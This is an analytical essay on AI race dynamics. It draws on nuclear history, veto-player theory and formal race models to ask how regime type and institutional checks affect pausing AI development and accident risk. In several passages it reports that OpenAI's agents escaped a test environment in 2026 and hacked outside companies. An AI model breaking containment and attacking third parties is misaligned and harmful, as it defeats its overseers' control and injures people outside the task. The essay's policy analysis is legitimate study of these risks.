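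North Korea is harder to explain in this way. Its first test largely failed, and Hymans reports that the second, in 2009, did not work properly either. But it kept going, and its sixth test, in 2017, was by far its most powerful. A poorly run program can eventually succeed if the ruler can keep paying for it and nobody can make the ruler stop. Delay would do more damage to an AI program, because the best models keep improving. A model finished twenty years late would be worth very little, even though a bomb finished that late would still deter an invader.

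### Can a ruler get advanced AI without building it?

A ruler may not need a government that can develop advanced AI if the country's companies can do it. DeepSeek designed its own models, and the Chinese government only had to let it work. This weakens the comparison with Iraq's nuclear program, where the state had to manage everything. But private investment is typically low in personalist regimes, so fewer rulers can rely on companies than we might expect.

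Other rulers could copy advanced AI instead of building it. Several companies publish the weights of their models, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports growing use of open models that need less computing power. A ruler could also steal a model that its developer had kept private. The history of the bomb suggests that a stolen model would be much easier to use than stolen or smuggled nuclear technology. Libya bought everything the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had for sale but could not make the parts work together. A stolen model is already complete, and running it takes only suitable chips and a few people who know how.

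But a copied or stolen model is only as good as the original was at the time. To build the next one, a ruler would need good researchers, whom dictators have struggled to attract. Hymans writes that former Soviet nuclear scientists much preferred Western institutions to working for brutal rulers. Argentina's Juan Perón did recruit a physicist, Ronald Richter, and announced in 1951 that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Perón learned from the world's reaction that this was false. A ruler today could at least test a model before announcing it. But AI researchers are highly paid and can easily move abroad, though China has many of its own. Copying and theft therefore work better for obtaining dangerous AI than for leading a race toward it.

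### How far chips hold China back

China has strong companies and many researchers, so it is a good test of whether a shortage of chips can hold back an otherwise capable country. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, Huawei's output equals 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, or roughly 25 times as much (Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

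The gap is also visible in individual data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much heat its cooling equipment could remove, and therefore how much power its chips could use. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they estimate that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a likely range from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers, but has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, at a cost of $13.3 billion.

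Neither comparison measures the two countries directly, because Nvidia sells chips around the world and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought, smuggled or rented abroad. But China's chip shortage looks hard to escape. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and export controls limit China's access to it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Horowitz and Kahn were right that controls on chips would leak, but smuggling on that scale would not close the gap.

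The United States could narrow the gap much faster by exporting chips to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

The effect on Chinese models has been smaller than one might expect from the chip figures. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), RAND predicted that they would match American models that year despite the shortage. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (late November 2026), Ahmed put the possible lag at up to nine months and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. A nine-month lag could matter a great deal in a race to automate AI research but would hardly matter to police using AI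 to look for protesters.

Whether China counts as personalist under Xi Jinping is disputed, but its chip shortage comes from export controls and the difficulty of making chips, not from one-man rule. Rulers of smaller countries are in an even weaker position. Huawei cannot easily supply them, because it put off global sales when Chinese customers wanted more chips than it could make (Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Rulers on good terms with Washington can buy American chips instead. In November 2025 the US government approved sales to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A ruler's ability to compete at the frontier may therefore depend more on having the right allies than on the quality of the state.

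### What a ruler would hear about safety

Bad management made the Iraqi and Libyan bomb programs less dangerous to other countries, because neither program produced a bomb. It would not have the same effect in AI if a ruler bought, copied or stole the main technology. The model would be as capable as it was for its developer, but the people running it might be less able to notice when something was wrong and more afraid to say so.

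A ruler would probably learn more about an AI system's abilities than about its dangers. Saddam could not tell whether his centrifuge team was making progress, but anyone can question a chatbot and compare its answers with a rival's. Public tests and foreign competitors would make it hard for engineers to pretend that a weak model was strong. They could hide a fault much more easily, especially if the model seemed to work well. So the bad information that slowed Iraq's bomb program might not slow an AI project, and it could leave the ruler more confident than the engineers that the model was safe.

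This danger does not require a personalist ruler. By 1983 the Soviet Union was a machine in Weeks's terms, not a personalist regime. That year, Soviet engineers discovered that inserting the control rods to shut down one type of reactor could briefly raise its power. When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button three years later, nobody had made clear to them how serious this fault was.

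## Do checks on a leader still favor caution when restraint is the active choice?

The Soviet engineers who knew about the fault could not have closed every reactor of that type themselves. A warning prevents nothing unless someone with authority acts on it, and that person may need other people's agreement. Researchers who study war see this need for agreement as a safeguard, because it can stop a leader from attacking. But companies are already developing AI, so stopping may be the decision that needs agreement.

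### How veto players protect the status quo

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard theory of veto players, the people or groups who can block a change of policy. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he argued that existing policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart. It also becomes harder to change if the members of each group think alike, because a reformer can find a new majority only in a divided chamber.

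In Greece, only the parliament has to agree to change a law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president all have to agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the president. Passing laws became easier in the European Union once it had fewer veto players. By custom, any one government could block a decision in the Council of Ministers, until the Single European Act of 1987 allowed a large majority to decide many questions. Within five years the member states had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market.

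However, adding a veto player does not always make policy harder to change. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) explains that a veto player whose views lie between those of two others makes no difference, because any change those two prefer will also suit the one in the middle. A French president from the same party as the parliamentary majority therefore adds little further constraint. But when the right controlled parliament during the presidency of François Mitterrand, a Socialist, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, and the government had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws.

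Tsebelis argues that checks protect the status quo whether or not it is good, so people who dislike the status quo should also dislike the institutions that protect it. In research on how wars start, the status quo is peace, so checks protect peace, but they can also prolong a war that has already begun. The political scientist David Cunningham found in 2006 that civil wars last longer when more of the warring parties can block a settlement.

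### The same checks with a different default

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a leader wants a change. Two other bodies must agree, and each approves with probability 0.5, whatever the other does. The change then happens with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, a quarter of what it would be under an unchecked leader. These checks reduce danger if the change is a war, but they make restraint less likely if the change is a pause in AI development.

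A law could reverse the result again by requiring approval before development continues. The leader who wants a pause with probability 0.2 wants to continue with probability 0.8. If both bodies must also agree to continue, and each does so with probability 0.5, development continues with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 and otherwise stops.

| Decision | If the leader and both bodies do not agree | Unchecked leader | Leader with two checks |
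|---|---|---|---|
| Start a war | Peace continues | 20% chance of war | 5% chance of war |
| Pause AI development | Development continues | 20% chance of a pause | 5% chance of a pause |
| Continue AI development under an approval law | Development stops | 20% chance of a pause | 80% chance of a pause |

With checks in place, a pause is 16 times as likely under the approval law, although the leader is no more cautious.

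The least realistic assumption is that the two bodies decide independently. If one party controls both and they always vote the same way, the chance of a pause without an approval law rises from 5 to 10 percent. If they always follow the leader, it is 20 percent, the same as with no checks. Checks also matter less when everyone is alarmed. After a serious accident, the leader might have an 80 percent chance of wanting a pause, and each body a 90 percent chance of approving it. A pause would then be about 65 percent likely, not far below the 80 percent for an unchecked leader. So checks obstruct restraint most while people still disagree about the danger, which is when a pause could prevent the first disaster.

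An approval law is a change to the status quo, so the bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models have to get past the House, Senate and president like any other bill. But if one passed, the same veto players would make it hard to repeal.

Government projects already face something like an approval law, because Congress usually has to vote them new money each year. In 1971, Congress ended funding for a supersonic airliner that President Nixon wanted to build. Checks would therefore favor caution if the United States tried to launch a national crash program in AI, but they favor continued development when companies pay for their own data centers.

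Even then, the number of veto players depends on the decision. The Commerce Department did not need a vote in Congress to end public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Checks are a greater obstacle to a general slowdown that has to last.

### Who could decide, and who could block, in earlier cases

Governments have held back or abandoned dangerous technologies before. Restraint happened in all of the cases below, so they cannot show how often checks prevented it, but they do show whose agreement it required.

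| Case | Status quo | Who decided | Who could block restraint | Was the regime constrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | An active weapons program | President Nixon | Nobody directly | Yes, but the president could decide this alone |
| Sweden's abandoned bomb program, 1950s and 1960s | No bomb, but continuing research | The government and ruling party | Nobody had to agree to leave the bomb unbuilt | Yes |
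| Germany's nuclear power moratorium, 2011 | Working commercial reactors | Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition, with the states | Coalition partners, parliament and courts | Yes |
| Libya's renunciation of its weapons programs, 2003 | An unfinished bomb program | Muammar Gaddafi | Nobody | No |

In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a biological capability, but they could only advise. On November 25 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks.

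A treaty on the same subject took 49 years, compared with six months when the president could decide alone. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, in 1925, but the Senate did not give the two-thirds consent needed for ratification until December 1974. Checks were only one cause of the delay, since several presidents did not press for a vote and later ones argued with senators about tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

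In Sweden, checks on the leader favored restraint. Military leaders asked for a nuclear weapon in the 1950s, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first inclined to agree. His Social Democratic party was deeply divided, with its women's organization strongly opposed, so the government put off the decision and in 1968 signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sweden had no bomb, so delaying the decision meant it remained without one. In the meantime, Swedish scientists continued to research defenses against nuclear weapons and learned much of what they would have needed to build one. Capability would also grow while a decision about AI was postponed, but companies would be improving the technology itself.

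Once a bomb program is running, slowing it down is the change that needs agreement. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, studied decisions to speed up such programs, which typically needed the head of state's approval. Pakistan started its program in 1972, accelerated it in 1975 and 1977, and slowed it only in 1989, when civilian and military leaders agreed that Pakistan could already deter an attack. They may also have wanted to reassure the United States, which was pressing them to stop.

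Koch also found that governments with more independent nuclear agencies were more likely to accelerate a bomb program. An independent body can push a program forward as well as hold it back, depending on what its members want. Military rulers start more disputes in Weeks's data, but Koch found that governments with weaker civilian control over the armed forces were less likely to accelerate a bomb program.

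Germany is the closest of these cases to AI because the reactors were commercial and already running. In 2010 Merkel's coalition had extended their working lives. Days after the Fukushima disaster began in March 2011, the government ordered the oldest reactors offline for three months. By the end of June parliament had voted by a large majority to close all of them by 2022, and the last ones closed in 2023. Germany has many veto players, but almost none wanted to keep the reactors open. Courts did not prevent the closures, although the government later agreed to pay energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

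Counting veto players shows whether leaders who want restraint can get it, but not why they want it. South Africa's government halted its nuclear program in 1989, destroyed its six bombs in 1991, and did not tell parliament until 1993. President F. W. de Klerk said it disarmed because the Soviet threat had disappeared. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) considers three possible explanations for such choices: security, domestic politics, and the wish to be seen as a modern or respectable state. He argues that each explains some cases well and others badly.

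### Restraint that one person can reverse

Gaddafi gave up his weapons programs in December 2003 after about nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. He had reasons to hurry, including sanctions, the invasion of Iraq and the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. But he also needed nobody's consent at home, so an unchecked ruler can sometimes adopt restraint faster than a democracy can.

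Such a ruler can also change course quickly. In November 2009 Libya suddenly refused to let its last highly enriched uranium leave the country, apparently because Gaddafi was unhappy with how the United States had treated him. It released the uranium about a month later. On February 29, 2012, North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear and long-range missile tests. Just over two weeks later it announced that it would launch a satellite on a long-range rocket, and the agreement collapsed.

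According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, most scholars assume that governments with more veto players are better at keeping commitments but worse at adapting to new conditions. If that is right, a personalist ruler may be better able to stop a single dangerous AI project quickly, while a constrained government may be better able to sustain a slowdown for years.

The United States has many veto players, but much of its AI policy rests on executive orders and voluntary agreements that a president can change alone. President Trump's statements shifted several times in the fall of 2026. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord with six technology companies. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that he signed an order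 the same day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described him as opposed to cooperating with Beijing.

In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Trump's tone changed much more than the law, which still did not limit the pace of AI development. A company deciding whether to slow down had little reason to expect the federal government to restrain its competitors.

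A new Congress may not make policy easier to change. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so Congress and a Republican president will be further apart on policy, which in Tsebelis's theory makes the status quo harder to change. In the worked example, the leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting a pause, so the chance of a pause could not exceed 20 percent even if both bodies were certain to approve it. Congress can override a veto, but that would take many Republican votes.

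### Why AI companies ask others to restrain them

A company can pause its own work without asking Congress, but competitors may not follow. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It needed no outside approval because it had written the rule itself.

On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open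 Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' statement. These tools would make a later pause easier, but development would still continue unless someone decided to use them.

Scientists have organized a voluntary pause before. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced the pause with safety rules. But there was almost no gene-splicing industry then, and Genentech, the company that did most to create one, was founded only in 1976. AI researchers are asking for restraint after their employers have committed hundreds of billions of dollars.

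Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the same conflict inside the companies in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied to calls for restraint that "the Chinese won't pause". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies often support a policy in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. If such lobbying succeeds, companies act as informal veto players, and each body that must approve a law gives them another chance to block it.

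The law can also make it harder for companies to restrain themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate to limit the rate of unchecked AI progress. He noted that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Companies can race without permission, but they may need it to slow down together.

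*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable but proposes legal speed limits. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report summarized in Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). A compulsory wait would briefly make restraint the default, because work would stop for a set time without anyone having to order it, but Anthropic can still shorten its own 14-day wait at any time.

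The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Gan used in his model of racing labs, thinks this is not enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

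Also on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Like an approval law, this would stop work at a limit unless the lab met the conditions for continuing. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify a penalty. OpenAI did stop work on its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent broke out of a test environment, and it says the pause hurt its competitive position. Yet the post containing the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

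A limit also needs a measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan (2026) argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after its first stage of training and before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore encourage labs to do more reinforcement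 learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would escape such a limit. Among open models trained to reason, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models (likely range 35 to 75 percent). A cap on perplexity could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the estimate also holds for the leading companies' private models. That is uncertain, particularly because a cap would push companies to work harder on methods it did not cover.

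### Pressure for restraint that a veto count misses

Free media, courts and elections can make leaders want restraint. Counting vetoes leaves this out because it takes the preferences of leaders and legislators as given. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. Reporters investigated, and a television documentary led Representative Richard McCarthy to press the army for answers. By the time Nixon's government began reviewing the weapons, they had become a political problem. In Germany, Baden-Württemberg held a state election two weeks after the Fukushima disaster began, and the Greens went on to lead a state government for the first time.

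The Soviet Union shows why openness matters separately from checks. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and there was no free press to investigate. Soviet leaders in those years had a check on their power, because they answered to a party elite, but they faced little public pressure to stop the program.

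In the worked example, public pressure would have to be strong to make up for two checks. If it affected only the leader, it would have to raise the chance that the leader wanted a pause from 20 to 80 percent to match the 20 percent chance of a pause under an unchecked leader. But pressure usually affects legislators too. If the leader and both bodies each had a 60 percent chance of favoring a pause, the chance of a pause would be about 22 percent, slightly higher than under the unchecked leader.

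Democracies may also have several bodies that can each impose some restraint alone. If any one of three could order a pause, and each did so independently with probability 0.2, the chance of a pause would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. In the United States, a state can sometimes regulate the models sold there, and a judge can sometimes halt illegal conduct. A state has much more difficulty stopping a company from training a model elsewhere, so it can restrain releases more easily than the pace of research.

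Public pressure can also favor speed. Voters who accept Bessent's argument about China may punish a leader for slowing down, and so may workers or investors who profit from AI. Courts that can protect the public from an AI company can also block an unlawful order for it to stop. So openness helps restraint most when people can see the danger and believe that stopping would reduce it.

AI has already had a visible warning, but that warning has not yet had the effect that Fukushima had in Germany. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. More than four months later, Congress had passed no law to slow AI development. Within four months of the Fukushima disaster, the German parliament had voted to close the country's reactors. The cases differ, though, because the escaped agents killed nobody and Germany was not competing with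 a rival to build more powerful reactors.

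## Does a taste for force predict tolerance of a shared accident?

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked outside companies. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this to happen. The victims had no part in the test, so developing AI can harm outsiders even before anyone sells a product or builds a weapon. In war, an attacker intends the harm and hopes to gain from it. An AI accident is a failure for its maker too, and a bad enough one would harm the maker along with everyone else.

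*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of racing: a country might fall behind its rival, the race might set off a war, or people might lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races posed the first two dangers but not the third. Weeks's findings about disputes apply to losing control of AI only if leaders who are quick to use force are also careless about accidents.

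### What makes a leader quick to use force

Weeks argues that personalist regimes select leaders who are drawn to force, but this leaves open which trait is involved. A long record of starting disputes could come from any of several traits, which affect the risk of an accident differently.

| Trait | How it can lead to war | Effect on the risk of an AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | The ruler is willing to hurt an opponent | Little direct effect, since an accident has no chosen target |
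| Risk tolerance | The ruler accepts a real chance of defeat | Raises it, even if the ruler understands the danger |
| Overconfidence | The ruler overrates the country's army | Raises it, because the ruler underrates the danger |
| Indifference to others' losses | Dead soldiers and civilians matter little to the ruler | Raises it most when the ruler expects to escape the harm |

Aggression and risk tolerance may go together in dictators, since those who seized power in a coup risked prison or death if it failed. But many personalist rulers came to power in other ways. Stalin rose through patient work in the party bureaucracy, and Kim Jong Un inherited his position.

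Military training does not reliably make people careless about accidents. The American and Soviet navies both trained officers to fight a nuclear war, and both put reactors in submarines. The US Navy has run reactors since the 1950s without a known meltdown. The Soviet navy had several serious reactor accidents, including one in 1961 on K-19, which the government had rushed into service to catch up with the Americans. Eight of the crew died of radiation exposure within weeks. Officers in both navies were equally prepared to use force, so the difference seems to lie in engineering, supervision and haste.

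In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone. Hans Bethe's calculations convinced his colleagues that this was practically impossible, and the United States went ahead with its first test in 1945. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that he told Hitler of a similar danger, and that Hitler disliked the thought of the earth turning into a burning star under his rule. Memoirs are weak evidence, and Germany never came close to a bomb, but the story suggests that a ruler can be extremely aggressive and still not want to destroy a world he hopes to control.

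### When the size of a catastrophe stops mattering

A leader who dreads a catastrophe might race anyway. Suppose two governments are close to deploying a very powerful AI system. The first to deploy gets a payoff of *W*, and the other gets a smaller payoff, *L*. Whoever goes first, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe that lowers each government's payoff by *D*. Leading is worth *W* − *qD* and following is worth *L* − *qD*. The difference is *W* − *L*, so the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect which is better.

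If *W* is 100, *L* is 0, *q* is 10 percent and *D* is 2,000, leading is worth −100 and following is worth −200. If *D* is 20,000, the values are −1,900 and −2,000. Both governments are far worse off in the second case, but each would still rather lead, because leading is again worth 100 more than following.

David Tan, a finance researcher, developed this argument more fully in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026). His model has two identical players who are risk-neutral, so they care only about average outcomes. The first to deploy gets nearly the whole prize. More time for safety research makes the AI more likely to be safe, but at any given moment it is equally likely to be safe whichever player deploys it. A catastrophe harms both players equally, and each expects that if it waits, the other will deploy.

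Tan compares two thresholds for the value of the prize. A player prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than *I*/π, where *I* is the cost of deploying and π is the chance that the AI is safe. But a player gains on average from deploying only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where *D* is the loss from a catastrophe. If *I* is 10, π is one half and *D* is 100, the first threshold is 20 and the second is 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because it raises only the upper threshold. If *D* is 1,000, the upper threshold is 1,020 and the lower one is still 20.

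Nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, according to a shorter version of the argument published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In the AI race, a player who refuses to build it expects to suffer the explosion anyway.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A government that does not launch a first strike can expect to avoid *D* if its enemy also holds back, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the same numbers, the government would attack only if victory were worth more than 120. If *D* rose to 1,000, that threshold would rise to 1,020. Fear of destruction can therefore restrain a leader in a nuclear crisis but have no effect in an AI race.

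If the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race, neither does how much a leader fears it or cares about the citizens it would kill. This holds even for leaders who are averse to risk, because they face the same catastrophe either way. A cautious president and a reckless dictator would be equally ready to race if they valued winning equally. For the research on dictators, this implies that regime type would matter only if it changed how much better leading seemed than following.

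### What brings the danger back into the decision

The result assumes that it doesn't matter who deploys, and fails otherwise. Tan relaxes this assumption by letting each player believe its own AI is safer than its rival's. The table uses the earlier numbers, with *D* at 20,000, and varies only the risk from the government's own system.

| Risk if it leads | Risk if its rival leads | Value of leading | Value of following | Better choice |
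|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −1,900 | −2,000 | Lead |
| 11% | 10% | −2,100 | −2,000 | Follow |
| 9% | 10% | −1,700 | −2,000 | Lead, by a wider margin |

The government should let its rival go first if hurrying adds one percentage point to the risk, but it has even more reason to race if it believes its own system is one point safer than its rival's. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with *D*. People who worry most about catastrophe can therefore be the most eager to race, if they also trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have justified building advanced AI partly as a way to make it safer. A taste for force has nothing to do with this motive, but overconfidence does, since the two sides cannot both be right that their own system is safer.

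A government's own project can also add to the danger even if it is no riskier than its rival's. Tan's model leaves this out because the game ends at the first deployment. If two projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent when both go ahead. The second government to deploy therefore adds 9 percentage points to the risk. With *D* at 20,000, that is an expected loss of 1,800 for that government, far more than a prize of 100.

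Comparing leading with following also leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. Both governments would then get zero, which is better than −100 or −1,900. So a government would wait if it were sure its rival would wait just as long. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon reached a similar conclusion for RAND in 2025. As Tan summarizes their work, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from an AI failure exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already racing.

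But governments have to judge whether the other side is racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, American officials who assume a race is inevitable could provoke one that China would otherwise have avoided.

Tan's assumption that the winner takes the whole prize is also doubtful. If the follower got 40 percent, a player in the model would not prefer to lead until the prize was worth 100, five times the original threshold. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI leads are short-lived, which suggests that a follower's share could be substantial. Tan's model fits best if they are wrong and one AI system gives its owner lasting dominance.

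The model also implies that a small disaster would not slow the race. Tan reasons that such a warning might lead players to expect a worse catastrophe. That would change nothing, because *D* cancels out, unless they already thought their own AI was safer, in which case they would speed up. But a developer can also learn from a warning that its own system is more dangerous than it thought, which would be a reason to slow down. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was temporary and is only one case, but it does not fit the view that warnings have no effect.

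The damage from the 2026 escapes was also shared unequally, since it fell on outside companies. A leader's indifference to others matters a great deal in an accident of this size, but less in a catastrophe that would also kill the leader.

### How hostility could make leaders less careful

Aggression can still raise the risk of an accident indirectly, by making a rival's success harder to bear. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Oxford technical report, 2013; *AI & Society*, 2016) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race, which includes this idea.

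Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise ends in disaster. If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. A team with zero enmity therefore doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

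When the teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. If μ is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 75 percent with two teams and 90 percent with five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case lowers the chance to 50 percent.

In this example, the chance of disaster rises from 75 to 83 percent if the two teams with an enmity of 1 learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, and so does a team that knows it is weak.

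The size of the catastrophe matters here, unlike in Tan's result, because a team that cuts its precautions raises the risk from its own AI. In the earlier notation, enmity equals (*W* − *L*)/(*W* + *D*). Suppose that *W* is 100 and *L* is 0. If a disaster is no worse than losing the race, *D* is also 0, enmity is 1 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If *D* is 300, enmity falls to 0.25, both teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. The two models differ mainly in whether a player can make its own AI safer by going more slowly than its rival. Developers usually can, to some extent, so Armstrong and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for decisions about testing.

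Under the model, the war findings could therefore apply to AI in one way. If personalist rulers hate losing to a rival more than other leaders do, they should accept a greater risk of an accident. Weeks's data do not measure this hatred, and it may depend more on the rivalry than on the regime. It can also change over time. Hitler disliked the idea of setting the earth on fire, but in March 1945, when he had lost the war, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories and bridges. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to its rival's victory.

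### Wars that nobody planned and races without fear

The line between deliberate wars and unwanted accidents is blurry. Two governments sometimes stumble into war because both expect to win or because each fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make this kind of mistake more likely. AI capabilities are harder to measure than numbers of planes and missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. Even an unfounded fear that AI could find and destroy a country's nuclear submarines might make its leaders quicker to attack in a crisis.

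Overconfidence is therefore the trait most likely to matter in both fields, particularly where subordinates hide bad news. This would be a reason to expect more AI accidents under personalist rulers, caused by poor judgment about danger rather than a taste for force.

Some leaders may race because they don't believe in the danger. President Trump, who has called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", has also said, in a line that Rendall and colleagues quote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believed both statements would see a huge prize and almost no risk, and could want to race without being aggressive or reckless. We cannot tell from racing alone whether a leader has accepted a danger or dismissed it, so researchers would need evidence of what the leader believed at the time, such as briefing papers or records of meetings.

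### Which governments protect people from accidents

A country's record of preventing accidents should be a better guide to whether it would risk an AI accident than its record of starting wars. Its accident record shows whether officials listen to warnings, enforce safety rules and spend money on dangers that may never materialize.

Most of the cross-national evidence concerns natural disasters. Governments cannot prevent earthquakes, but they can make sure buildings withstand them. In 2005 the economist Matthew Kahn found that less democratic countries suffered significantly higher death tolls from natural disasters. A later review, *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021), concludes that democracy and good government reduce vulnerability and that corruption increases it.

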